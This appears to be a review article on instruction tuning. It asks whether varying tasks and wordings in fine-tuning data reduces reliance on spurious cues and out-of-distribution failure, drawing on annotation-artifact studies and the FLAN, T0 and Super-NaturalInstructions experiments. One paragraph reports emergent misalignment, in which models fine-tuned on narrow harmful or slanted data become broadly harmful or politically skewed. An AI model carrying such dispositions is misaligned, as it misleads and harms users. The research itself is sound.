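# Does diversifying instructions in fine-tuning data reduce inherited bias and out-of-distribution failure in language models?

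## Instruction tuning, inherited bias and the meanings of diversity

In instruction tuning, developers take a language model that can continue a text and train it further on pairs of instructions and desired answers until it carries out requests. The people or models that write these pairs introduce unintended regularities, such as a stock opening phrase, a fixed layout, or one kind of request that is always worded the same way. The model can learn such a regularity along with the task or instead of it. It then does well on prompts like those in its training data but fails or behaves badly on others.

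A common remedy is to make the instructions more varied. Researchers who have tested it use "bias", "diversity" and "out of distribution" in several senses, and their results can be reconciled only if these senses are kept separate.

### From pretraining to instruction tuning

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in a large body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of one model family and reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Post-training, which then turns the model into an assistant, used less than a hundredth as many tokens (45 billion, by the count in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment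 Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, 2026).

Pretraining alone does not make a model follow requests. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, give the example of a prompt that asks for a three-sentence summary of an article on daylight saving time. A model fresh from pretraining would probably just continue the article. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given answers instead. With xᵢ for a prompt and yᵢ for its reference answer, the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is in the notation of *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026)

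L = − Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

This is the negative log-likelihood of the reference answers. In natural logarithms, an answer that the model gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one that it gives a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. An answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the answer tokens before it. The prompt's tokens add nothing because SFT sets their loss to zero, as Xiao and Zhu explain. Sensitivity to part of an instruction therefore lowers the loss only to the extent that it helps predict the answer.

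Instruction tuning is SFT on instruction–answer pairs, usually from many tasks, such as summarising an article, translating a sentence into French, or saying whether an email is spam. Dataset builders often make these pairs by combining a template, a fixed instruction such as "Translate the text from English to Chinese", with sentences from an existing collection. A single template can yield thousands of examples with the same instruction. The early mixtures FLAN, T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions reduced this uniformity by using more tasks, more wordings, or both.

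### Three things called bias

Inherited bias here means any unwanted regularity in a model's behaviour that comes from its pretraining or fine-tuning data. The term covers at least three phenomena.

Some biases are accidental patterns in a dataset. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) examined SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. They found that a large number of individual words, including common ones like "for" and "near", appeared with one of the three labels more often than expected by chance.

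Other biases resemble those of people and may be cognitive or social. One cognitive bias is a tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion sounds believable. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a social bias in a hiring tool that Amazon developed from past human decisions. The tool favoured men, and removing applicants' names did not help because the names of women's colleges still revealed which applicants were women.

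Models can also inherit unwanted dispositions, such as a political slant or a readiness to give harmful advice. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, trained a model on financial advice from right-leaning Reddit posts, and its answers on unrelated political topics moved to the right. They explain both this shift and emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour of some models fine-tuned only on narrow harmful examples, by how the data was compiled. The selection tied a persona or slant to the task, so the two are "statistically indistinguishable" within the data. On this account, a harmful disposition is an accidental pattern like a stray word, but much larger. The explanation relies on the modelling assumption that each training example's effect is the sum of a task part and a persona part.

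If the instruction data introduced a bias, different instruction data might prevent it. But if the model already learned the bias in pretraining, from trillions of tokens of human writing, the new instruction data would have to undo it.

### What varies, and what a test changes

Task diversity is the number and spread of different tasks in the training data, such as summarisation, translation, arithmetic and spam detection. Wording diversity is the number of phrasings for the same task, such as "Summarise this article", "Give me the gist" and "What are the main points?" Semantic diversity is how widely the instructions' meanings range across subject areas, for instance from court rulings to recipes. Context diversity is the variety in what surrounds the request, such as the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model), a list of available tools, the format, or the situation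 that the prompt describes. A dataset can have much more of one kind than another; for example, a thousand tasks with one template each have high task diversity but no wording diversity.

These kinds of diversity need not have the same effect, so a claim that diversity helps should specify which kind. In *From Macro to Micro*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small open model, on sets of 10,000 examples. They varied the number of topics in the instructions, the number of descriptive tags (for subject and intent, for example), and the number of distinct mid-frequency tokens. Between the least and the most diverse set, their fitted lines rise by about 2.4 points for topics and 4.9 for tags but fall by 5.5 for tokens, on a scale where 50 means parity with a random selection. The scores measure general answer quality, not bias, and varying vocabulary is not quite the same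 as rewording.

"Out of distribution" (OOD) is just as incomplete by itself. It means different from the training data in some stated respect, and four respects recur in this literature:

- new wording: a familiar task in a phrasing that the training data lack;
- a new task: a request of a kind that the training data do not contain;
- a harder task: the same kind of request with longer or more complex material;
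- a new setting: a familiar request in other surroundings, for example inside a program that lets the model use tools.

Xiao and Zhu formalise part of this distinction. A model generalises within a task if its average performance on new inputs, under one fixed instruction, exceeds some threshold. It generalises across tasks if its average performance on new pairs of instruction and input exceeds some threshold. Neither kind of generalisation implies the other.

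### How a cue takes the place of the request

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature of the prompt and the answer that holds in the training data but isn't part of the task. Such a feature is a cue, which the model may use in place of the request's meaning. Geirhos and colleagues built a simple example with images. In their training set, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small neural network classified new images with the same pattern very well, but dropped to random guessing when location no longer predicted shape, because it had learned location. The training images gave the network no reason to prefer shape, since either feature was enough to classify them all correctly.

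The SFT loss depends only on the probabilities the model gives to the reference answers. If a cue and the true request predict those answers equally well throughout the training data, a model that relies on the cue can reach the same loss as one that relies on the request. Which one the model uses then depends on other things, such as its architecture, its earlier training and which pattern is easier to learn.

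Researchers disagree about which correlations are "spurious". Gardner and colleagues hold that in a language-understanding task no single word should carry information about the label by itself. "Amazing" usually marks a favourable film review, but a competent reader would not rely on the word alone. By that standard, all simple correlations between words and labels are spurious. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied that nearly every word in real text correlates with some label, and that it takes domain knowledge to tell which correlations threaten a model's reliability. His view is more workable for instruction data, because the word "summarise" predicts a summary and ought to, even if it misleads in "Translate this, don't summarise it".

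Uniform data can also be too narrow, even without a misleading cue. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) distinguishes an irrelevant feature that marks the correct answers, such as a date that appears in 90% of them, from narrowness, as when every correct answer to a maths problem lies between 1 and 5. Narrow data don't specify what a model should do outside the range they cover.

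Collecting more data in the same way fixes neither problem. Gardner and colleagues show why with a simple model of biased collection. Suppose a word is equally common with two labels, but the collector discards an example with probability r whenever the word appears with the second label. Of the remaining examples that contain the word, a share of 1/(2 − r) have the first label, which is two thirds when r = 0.5. This share does not depend on the size of the dataset, so a larger collection only makes the skew easier to detect.

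### The "Please" example

Suppose a training set has 500 prompts asking for a summary, all of which open with "Please", and 500 asking for a translation, none of which do. A model could fit these data by doing what each request asks, or by summarising when the prompt opens with "Please" and translating otherwise. If it gives each reference answer a probability of 0.9, the total loss is about 105 under either rule. The two rules give different results only on prompts such as "Please translate this letter", where the second rule produces a summary.

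Mutual information measures how strong such a cue is. It is the amount by which knowledge of one variable reduces uncertainty about another. With Y for the task and A for the presence or absence of "Please", the formula that Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, give is

I(Y; A) = Σ P(y, a) log [ P(y, a) / (P(y) P(a)) ]

where the sum runs over all combinations of task and cue. Logarithms to base 2 give the result in bits. Only two combinations occur in the example, each with probability 1/2, while P(y) P(a) is 1/4. Each contributes ½ × log₂ 2, and the total is 1 bit, exactly enough to settle a choice between two equally likely tasks.

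If "Please" instead appears on a random half of the summary prompts and a random half of the translation prompts, all four combinations have probability 1/4, so every logarithm is zero and so is the mutual information. The "Please" rule now picks the wrong task for 500 prompts. If it gives each of their reference answers a probability of 0.01, its loss is about 2,355, compared with 105 for the rule that follows the request. The table compares this change with some others.

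| Training data | Share of "Please" prompts that ask for a summary | Information in "Please" about the task |
|---|---|---|
| Original 1,000 prompts | 100% | 1 bit |
| "Please" on 450 summary and 50 translation prompts | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Original plus 500 translation prompts with "Please" | 50% | 0.25 bits |
| "Please" on a random half of both kinds | 50% | 0 bits |
| Original plus 9,000 prompts for other tasks, none with "Please" | 100% | 0.29 bits |

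Translation prompts with "Please" are counterexamples because they pair the cue with a different answer. The one-sided repair in the third row is incomplete, because a prompt without "Please" is still always a translation. Gardner and colleagues derived a related condition for repairing datasets by editing existing examples: under strong independence assumptions, the edits remove the pattern if they change the correct label half the time. In a set of yes/no questions where edits typically changed the label 43% of the time, the edited examples were almost free of telltale words. In a set of film reviews where every edit reversed the label, the edited examples had about as many telltale words as the originals.

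Even a few counterexamples in the training data can make a model much less reliant on a misleading pattern. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) examined a training set of 393,000 sentence pairs in which high word overlap usually meant that one sentence followed from the other. Only 727 pairs had a second sentence that used only words from the first but did not follow from it. When the researchers removed the pairs that most strongly countered the pattern, most pretrained models fell to near chance on a test where overlap misleads. Removing the same number of random pairs did not have this effect. In paraphrase recognition, 247 counterexamples helped little, apparently because the sentences were longer and the differences subtler.

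In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the "Please" example, but with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers the model produces, instead of SFT. They took 500 factual questions, for which web search is useful, and 500 maths problems, which call for a Python interpreter, and attached a cue to only one kind. After training with a web-index tag on the factual questions, the model's search rate on school maths problems was 40.1% with the tag and 0.9% without it. They then used an instruction about answer format as the cue and gradually weakened its link to factual questions. When all the prompts with the cue were factual questions, the cue raised needless searching on harder maths problems by 21.7 percentage points. The increase was 11.7 points when 80% were factual questions, and zero at 70%. Each condition had a single training run, so the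 exact threshold is uncertain, but the effect disappeared well before the data were balanced.

The same experiment shows a limit of mutual information. Tags that looked like computer code, attached only to the maths problems, carried the same 1 bit but produced hardly any needless use of Python. The model had made little progress on those problems in training, and Yang and colleagues suggest that a model links a cue only to behaviour it has learned well. Bell and colleagues note more generally that mutual information reflects how often cue and answer coincide, but not how easily a model can learn the cue or the task.

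That limit applies to the last row of the table, where 9,000 extra prompts greatly increase task diversity. The mutual information falls to 0.29 bits, but only because summaries are now rare. "Please" remains a perfect sign of a summary, and no prompt in the enlarged set penalises a model for treating it as one. The extra tasks might still help, because the model has to use the content of the request to answer them and may come to do so for summaries as well. Whether that happens cannot be determined by arithmetic. The nine cases that follow examine whether a model fine-tuned on more varied instructions relies less on cues, shows less inherited bias and fails less often out of distribution, and which kind of variety works against which bias.

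## Annotation instructions that leave patterns in training data

Many datasets for training and testing language models come from crowdworkers, people who write short examples online for pay. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) traced some of the uniformity in such datasets to annotation instructions, which are the guidelines researchers give to the workers, not prompts for a model. These guidelines usually include a few sample questions. If the samples share a wording, workers tend to copy it, and it becomes overrepresented in the dataset. A model trained on that dataset may then handle the wording better than the task as a whole.

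### From sample questions to a dataset

MC-TACO is a benchmark of common sense about time. Its guidelines for writing questions about the duration of events gave three examples, which asked how long Jack played basketball, how long he did his homework and how long it took him to get a visa. All three began with "how long did". Parmar and colleagues searched the workers' questions for a broader pattern, "how long" followed by any of 20 auxiliary verbs, such as "was" or "does". They found it in 87.6% of the questions, although workers could also have written "What is the duration of" or "For how much time".

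The study covered 14 benchmarks, most of them for question answering. The researchers read the guidelines by hand, looked for repeated sequences of at least two words, merged those with similar meanings or a large overlap, and kept the most frequent as the benchmark's dominant pattern. On average, this pattern covered 73% of the sample questions and about 60% of the questions that workers wrote. In some benchmarks, it was more common in the workers' questions than in the samples. In Quoref, which tests whether a reader can tell whom or what an expression refers to, 36% of the samples but 57% of the training questions asked for a name, as in "What is the full name of the person who...". A longer list of samples did not prevent this. The guidelines for ClariQ, a set of clarifying questions, had 18 samples, more than twice the average, and the pattern still rose from 72% to 85%.

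Imitation explains only some of this, because several of the patterns are as general as "What" plus an auxiliary verb, which begins many English questions anyway. Only one of the seven samples for the benchmark MultiRC had this form, yet 38% of the training questions did, and one sample can hardly explain so many. Parmar and colleagues argue that benchmarks for similar tasks have different dominant patterns, which match each benchmark's own guidelines. Better evidence of the samples' influence comes from a small experiment in which they asked graduate students to write questions from the MC-TACO and Quoref guidelines, with and without the samples. "How long" questions made up 68% of the total with samples and 38% without. For questions about a name, the shares were 32% and 8%. These figures are rough because there were only ten participants, but the samples clearly had an effect.

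### What models learn from the pattern

Parmar and colleagues then fine-tuned models on seven of the benchmarks, once on only the training questions with the dominant pattern and once on all the training questions. They scored the models separately on test questions with and without the pattern. The table gives results for T5-base, a model with 220 million parameters, on every benchmark except DROP. For DROP, which tests numerical reasoning about passages, they used NumNet+, a somewhat larger model with special components for arithmetic. The scores are F1, which measures agreement with the reference answer, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

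| Benchmark | Trained on pattern questions, tested with pattern | Trained on pattern questions, tested without | Trained on all questions, tested with pattern | Trained on all questions, tested without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClariQ | 30.5 | 27.4 | 30.5 | 26.9 |
| DROP | 75.7 | 31.8 | 76.0 | 78.9 |
| MultiRC | 40.5 | 33.7 | 40.5 | 39.0 |
| PIQA | 20.7 | 15.0 | 20.7 | 19.8 |
| Quoref | 85.9 | 66.0 | 86.7 | 73.1 |
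| ROPES | 57.0 | 42.0 | 59.9 | 48.7 |
| SciQA | 80.7 | 79.7 | 80.6 | 80.2 |
| Average | 55.9 | 42.2 | 56.4 | 52.4 |

Adding the training questions that lack the pattern cut the average gap from 13.7 points to 4.0. The full training sets are also larger, DROP's by 60%, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. But scores on the pattern questions barely changed, which suggests that quantity was not the main reason the gap shrank. In DROP, wording may not have been the main reason either. Its pattern covers questions such as "How many yards", whose answers are numbers, whereas many of the others ask for a name or a phrase. A model trained only on the pattern questions saw few answers of that kind.

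Parmar and colleagues take the remaining gap as a sign that benchmark scores overstate what models can do, because most of the test questions share the pattern too. That is plausible, but questions without the pattern might also be harder. Their evidence that larger models are less sensitive to the pattern is weaker than it looks. After training on pattern questions alone, the average score was 24.5% lower on questions without the pattern for the base models and 8.3% lower for T5-large (770 million parameters). But only the base models' average includes DROP, and on the six benchmarks that both averages cover, the figures are about 16% and 8%. With BART, another family of models, the larger version had practically no advantage after training on all questions (10.4% against 10.5%).

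Most of these patterns make the data narrow but, unlike "Please" in the earlier example, don't signal the answer. "How long" opens nearly all the duration questions in MC-TACO, whatever the answer. Guidelines can also produce patterns that do signal the answer. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found such cues in SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs. The SNLI guidelines used the sentence "Two dogs are running through a field", with "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a sentence that follows from it, and a sentence about puppies running "to catch a stick" as an example of one that might be true. In the finished dataset, "animal" and "outdoors" were signs that the second sentence followed from the first, and clauses of purpose were signs that it might be true. A simple classifier that saw only the second sentence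 chose the right one of three labels for 67% of the test pairs, against 34% for always choosing the most common label. The examples cannot account for all the cues. "Nobody" and "no" became strong signs of contradiction, even though the example contradiction, which put the pets on a couch, contained no negation.

### The habits of individual workers

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, looked for the source of bias in the workers themselves. They fine-tuned BERT-base, a small pretrained model, on the science questions of OpenBookQA, the everyday questions of CommonsenseQA and the sentence pairs of MNLI, a dataset similar to SNLI. Adding the worker's identity to each example raised accuracy by 4.2, 1.7 and 1.6 points respectively, although the gain for CommonsenseQA was not statistically significant. The model could also learn to recognise workers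 from their text alone, with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91 out of 1 for the five most productive writers of CommonsenseQA, but below 0.5 for those of MNLI.

Geva and colleagues next held out all the examples written by a group of five less productive workers and trained on everyone else's. For OpenBookQA, accuracy on the unseen workers' questions was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random sample of the same size, in all five groups tested. The other two datasets gave mixed results. Some workers may just write harder questions, so Geva and colleagues ran a further test with the most productive workers. They moved 10% to 30% of one worker's questions into the training set and removed other examples to keep its size constant. In OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on that worker's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points. If difficulty had been the problem, adding so few examples should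 not have made much difference. Accuracy on MNLI hardly changed, perhaps because it has 400,000 examples, divided more evenly among 380 workers.

This practical form of wording diversity helped. But it would not remove a pattern that comes from the guidelines, because new workers would read the same samples. Geva and colleagues recommend that different workers write the training and test sets, but this safeguard can miss such a pattern entirely for the same reason. Parmar and colleagues suggest varying the samples instead. Dataset builders could keep a growing pool of diverse questions, show each worker a different random selection, and check for repeated wordings during collection.

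### Rebalancing a finished dataset

If the data already exist, the builders can edit them. *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method for instruction-tuning data that aims for zero information gain, meaning zero mutual information between a biased feature and the answer.

The method first fine-tunes a model on the original data, so that the model picks up any biases in the data. It then uses this model to look for biased features in each task separately. The search uses a technique from *Causal-Guided Active Learning for Debiasing Large Language Models* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2024), in which a language model picks out biased examples and works out the pattern behind them. Next, the method rewrites examples until the answers have the same distribution with the feature as without it. Finally, it applies ordinary supervised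 fine-tuning to the pretrained model, using the new data.

If 300 of 500 contradictory sentence pairs contain "not", compared with 50 of 500 pairs in which one sentence follows from the other, a pair with "not" is a contradiction 86% of the time, and the information gain from the word is 0.21 bits. Rewriting the data to remove "not" from 125 contradictions and add it to 125 of the other pairs leaves 175 pairs with the word in each group, which reduces the gain to zero. This adds no tasks or examples, but supplies combinations of word and label that were lacking, much as counterexample data do. Models trained on rewritten data generalise better across different tasks, according to the 2025 paper.

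Unlike many older methods, this one does not require a person to know the biased feature in advance. It still has to describe the feature in words and detect it in each example before balancing the data, which is feasible for negation but much harder for a slant or persona that runs through a whole dataset. The experiments also balance only one feature per task and exclude open-ended tasks, which have no short list of answers to balance.

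Removing one cue can also strengthen another. A rewriter barred from using "not" could turn "The man is not eating" into "The man is sleeping", but "sleeping" is itself a sign of contradiction in SNLI. Gururangan and colleagues saw the same difficulty with deletion. Dropping every contradiction that contains "no" makes the word a sign of the other two labels. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) make a more general argument with four short reviews. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative, so each single word is balanced across the two labels. A model can still memorise the four pairs and misread "not very good" as praise because it contains "very good", but balancing the pairs as well would leave the model nothing to learn from.

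Rebalancing would not help with MC-TACO either. If every question began with "how long", the phrase would carry no information about the answers, so the method would leave it unchanged. Fixing this requires writing questions with other wordings.

### When models write the data

Developers now often have language models write instruction data, so it matters whether the findings about crowdworkers also apply to models. Proebsting and Poliak (2025) came close to testing this directly in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*. They gave the SNLI guidelines, including the sample about the dogs, almost unchanged to three models from 2023: GPT-4, the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, and Mistral 7B. A classifier that saw only the second sentence of each pair was right 86% to 96% of the time on the models' data and 72% on the crowdworkers'. A simpler classifier that used only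 ten words exceeded 60% accuracy on each model's data, but on the crowdworkers' data it barely beat always guessing the most common label.

Some of the cues probably come from the samples. In Mistral's data the capitalised word "There", as in "There are animals outdoors", occurred 16,707 times, and in 99% of cases the sentence followed from the first. Other cues seem to come from the model itself. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 pairs, typically to contradict whatever people were doing in the first sentence. A dataset written by one model therefore has both problems, much like the work of a single prolific worker who follows the samples closely. The comparison with crowdworkers slightly disadvantages the models, because they handled each first sentence separately and so could not follow the advice, which crowdworkers received, to avoid reusing a sentence.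 Proebsting and Poliak also used only one prompt and did not establish how much the cues would harm a model trained on the data.

Models copy from samples when they generate tables as well as sentence pairs. Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) had models generate table rows, such as census records, from sample rows (*In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*). When they skewed the samples, the generated rows shifted too, even when the skew was mild.

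The mechanism that Parmar and colleagues describe thus seems to apply to models, but their percentages do not, and model-written data need not be uniform. *Unnatural Instructions* (2022) describes an early dataset that a model wrote almost without human help. It reports more diverse instructions and more creative tasks than crowdworkers usually produce, and models trained on the data beat models trained on human-written datasets on several benchmarks. Which model writes the data also matters. In *BARE* (2025), a Llama model that had only been pretrained wrote more varied maths problems than its instruction-tuned version did. A small model trained on the more varied set solved 22.5% of the problems in a school maths test, against 17.8% with the other set.

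Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* that adding randomness when generating instructions made them more varied on the surface but did not reliably make them more useful for training. They got better results by asking for problems that exercised a model's weak skills and keeping those on which its answers were plausible but inconsistent. For a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, this raised the average score on four reasoning benchmarks to 72.9, compared with 71.9 for human-written data and 71.5 for Self-Instruct, a standard way of having a model write new instructions from a few examples. These gains are in accuracy, and none of the three comparisons measured whether the trained models relied less on cues.

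## FLAN, T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions: more tasks against more wordings

The repeated wordings in crowdsourced benchmarks were accidental. In 2021 and 2022, FLAN, T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions deliberately varied instructions to train models to carry out kinds of requests missing from the training data. The models are long out of date, but the experiments are still useful because some varied tasks and wordings separately. More tasks generally helped, while extra wordings helped in T0 but made almost no difference in FLAN.

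### From datasets to prompts

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) sorted 62 public datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation, sentiment analysis and reading comprehension. They wrote ten templates for each dataset. Most described the original task, but up to three reversed it, for example by asking for a film review instead of asking whether a review was positive. During training, each example appeared in a randomly chosen template. They used at most 30,000 examples per dataset so that the largest ones would not dominate. They fine-tuned a Google model with 137 billion parameters on this data and called the result FLAN.

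Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) collected prompt templates for T0, an 11-billion-parameter model, through an open call (*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*). They encouraged the 36 contributors to be creative, but required grammatical prompts that a newcomer to the task would understand. The resulting pool had 2,073 templates for 177 datasets, and T0 was trained on part of it.

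One small dataset from this pool, used only for testing, shows how templates work. Each item has a premise and a hypothesis, and the model must say whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. In one item, the premise is that a taxpayer met with an accountant to get help filing taxes, and the hypothesis is that the accountant sought help filing taxes. The correct answer is no. Four of the ten templates are below, with P for the premise and H for the hypothesis.

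| Template | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Given P Should we assume that "H" is true? Yes or no? | No |
| P Are we justified in saying that "H"? Yes or no? | No |
| Suppose P Can we infer that "H"? Yes or no? | No |
| P Question: H True or False? | False |

The ten templates turn one item into ten prompts with practically the same meaning. Nine of them end in "Yes or no?", so they vary less than you might expect from ten templates. Some of T0's training templates are more unusual. In one, an administrator of the question site Quora asks whether to merge two posts. Others change the task, for instance by asking for a document that fits a given summary.

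*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) instead collects many tasks, 1,616 of 76 types, with only one instruction for each task. Every instruction has the same layout, with a definition of the task followed by examples of correct and incorrect answers. The definitions average 57 words, compared with 25 for the templates in T0's pool and 8 for FLAN's.

All three teams tested their models on types of task that were absent from training. Holding out single datasets would have been too lenient, since a model trained on one set of film reviews has already practised the task it would face in another. The FLAN team therefore held out whole clusters of similar tasks and trained a separate model for each cluster it tested. When it tested entailment (whether one sentence follows from another), it also removed paraphrase detection from the training data because the two tasks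 were too similar. The T0 team kept paraphrase detection, arguing that paraphrases must entail each other and that two of its entailment test sets contained almost no such pairs. The Super-NaturalInstructions team held out 12 categories containing 154 tasks and dropped any training task that shared a source dataset with a test task, which left 757 training tasks in English.

Whether a task counts as new thus depends on how researchers group tasks into clusters. A held-out test also changes the task and the wording at once, so either could cause a failure. FLAN and T0 tested each dataset in several wordings, which made it possible to separate the two causes.

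### More tasks

Wei and colleagues held out three clusters of tasks (entailment, commonsense reasoning and answering questions from memory), then trained on one to seven of the other clusters. The average score on the held-out clusters rose with each addition except sentiment analysis, and showed no sign of levelling off at seven. Each added cluster also brought in new datasets, so a second experiment kept the seven clusters fixed and varied the number of datasets in each. Using up to four datasets per cluster instead of one improved the average by almost 10%.

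The Super-NaturalInstructions experiments compared adding training tasks with adding examples per task. A model with 3 billion parameters kept improving on unseen tasks as training tasks were added, up to all 757, but its score levelled off at 64 examples per task. Extra tasks could also make up for a smaller model. A model with 770 million parameters trained on 757 tasks scored 48.0 on a 100-point measure of overlap with the reference answers, close to the 48.4 scored by the 3-billion model trained on 128 tasks.

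Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) extended the range to 1,836 tasks in *The Flan Collection*. They used Google's Flan 2022 training mixture, which combined the data of FLAN, T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions with further material for reasoning, dialogue and programming. They trained models of five sizes on random subsets of 8 tasks up to the full 1,836. One test was MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects that was not in the training data. MMLU scores kept rising up to the full 1,836 tasks for all but the smallest model. On tasks that were in every training subset, however, scores peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, less so for larger models.

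Both Wang and colleagues and Longpre and colleagues describe the growth on unseen tasks as log-linear. With n for the number of tasks and s for the score, this means

s(n) = a + b log₂ n

where a and b are constants. Every doubling of the number of tasks adds the same b points, so going from 800 to 1,600 tasks helps only as much as going from 8 to 16. A single extra task is worth about a hundred times less at 800 than at 8. If the formula held exactly from 8 to 1,836 tasks, the first 200 would account for 59% of the total gain. Returns diminish quickly, but the formula has no ceiling.

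It also wrongly treats all tasks as equally useful. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned the same 3-billion-parameter model on each of the earlier mixtures and on their own mixture, then tested the resulting models on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks. A zero-shot prompt contains only the request, while a few-shot prompt also includes some solved examples.

| Training mixture | MMLU, zero-shot | MMLU, few-shot | BIG-Bench Hard, zero-shot | BIG-Bench Hard, few-shot |
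|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | 41.4 | 34.8 | 28.1 | 28.3 |
| T0's pool of templates | 46.1 | 34.1 | 26.0 | 30.8 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 35.6 | 31.1 | 10.4 | 15.6 |
| Flan Collection | 50.3 | 52.4 | 26.2 | 39.3 |

Super-NaturalInstructions has far more tasks than the other two early mixtures but came last on all four tests. Its single layout is a plausible reason, and Longpre and colleagues cite another team that linked the mixture's limited benefit to its format and instruction design. But the mixtures differ in too many other ways for this comparison to prove that the layout was the cause.

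### More wordings

Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates per dataset to keep the model from overfitting to any one template. To test this, they trained versions with one, four and ten templates per dataset. Using more templates had a very small effect on the average score when there was one dataset per cluster, and no effect when there were up to four.

Having instructions at all mattered much more. The average score over four types of unseen task was 37.3 when the training prompts contained only inputs, 46.6 when each prompt began with the name of its task and dataset, and 55.2 with FLAN's ordinary templates. The name identifies every training task perfectly, much like the "Please" in the earlier example, so the model gets little practice in interpreting requests.

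Webson and colleagues ran a similar comparison on T0 and found that extra wordings helped. They trained one version with a single random template per dataset, one with all the templates for each dataset's original task (5.7 on average), and one that also included templates that change the task (8.03 in total on average). All versions trained for the same number of steps. The table averages their median scores across 11 held-out datasets, with each median taken over several test wordings. The last column leaves out CB, an entailment dataset with only 56 test items, where one answer changes the score by 1.8 points.

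| Training | Average of median scores | Average without CB |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction tuning | 43.2 | 44.2 |
| One template per dataset | 57.3 | 57.9 |
| All templates for the original tasks | 60.0 | 59.5 |
| Templates that change the task added | 62.5 | 60.9 |

Most of the improvement came with the first template. Rewordings of the original tasks added 2.7 points, or 1.6 without CB. They also made the model somewhat less sensitive to phrasing. Webson and colleagues measured this sensitivity by the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of scores across test wordings. The range narrowed on 7 of the 11 datasets with the rewordings, and on 8 when the task-changing templates were added.

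The effect was different when the researchers increased the number of training datasets from 39 to 49 and then to 55. Only five test datasets were left out of training at all three sizes. The range of scores narrowed on one of them at the first step and on two at the second. Webson and colleagues state that all five medians rose both times, but in their detailed scores three fell at the first step. The median on the entailment dataset RTE dropped from 81.2 to 65.0. With 55 datasets, all five medians were above their starting values.

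A narrow range of scores across wordings is a good sign only if the scores are high. Webson and colleagues also tried ten wordings of RTE on GPT-3, a much larger model without instruction tuning. Nine gave results close to guessing, so the interquartile range was only 1.3 points. T0 remained sensitive to some changes. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses the best continuation of a text, its median score was 33.7% with instructions and 57.9% without them, while guessing would give 25%. Later studies tested this sensitivity further with reworded and misleading instructions.

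### Why FLAN and T0 seem to disagree

The conflict is smaller than it first appears. Seven of T0's test datasets were also in the test set Wei and colleagues used when they varied the number of clusters. On these seven, going from one template to all the templates for the original tasks raised T0's median by an average of 1.1 points and its mean by 2.0. Wei and colleagues might well have called such a gain negligible. It could also be partly luck, because the T0 baseline used one randomly chosen template per dataset.

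The two groups also measured different things. For their template comparison, Wei and colleagues reported average scores but not the variation between wordings, so a gain in stability would not have shown up. The finished FLAN model had room for such a gain on some datasets. Its scores had a standard deviation across test wordings of 7.9 points on RTE and 14.7 on CB, but only 1.4 on the first part of ANLI, another entailment dataset. Adding solved examples to the prompt cut the figure for CB to 4.4, which suggests that some of the sensitivity came from uncertainty about what the prompt required.

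Model size might matter too. FLAN was more than ten times as large as T0, and Wei and colleagues suggest that models of that size do not easily overfit to a single task. If so, a large model would gain less from extra templates. But neither group tested different numbers of templates at several model sizes, and FLAN and T0 also differ in architecture and pretraining.

Another of FLAN's findings about size did not hold for other models. Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse on unseen tasks, and proposed that some 40 training tasks had used up the models' capacity. Webson and colleagues saw gains at 3 billion parameters. Longpre and colleagues found that even a model with about 220 million parameters kept improving on unseen tasks as the number of training tasks rose to 1,836. Limited capacity alone therefore cannot explain why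 FLAN's smaller versions got worse.

Webson and colleagues also suggest, as an explanation, that their templates varied more in length and style. The Quora administrator template and the greater average length of templates in their pool support this, but they did not test it. A direct test would have to train the same model on similar templates and, separately, on an equal number of dissimilar ones.

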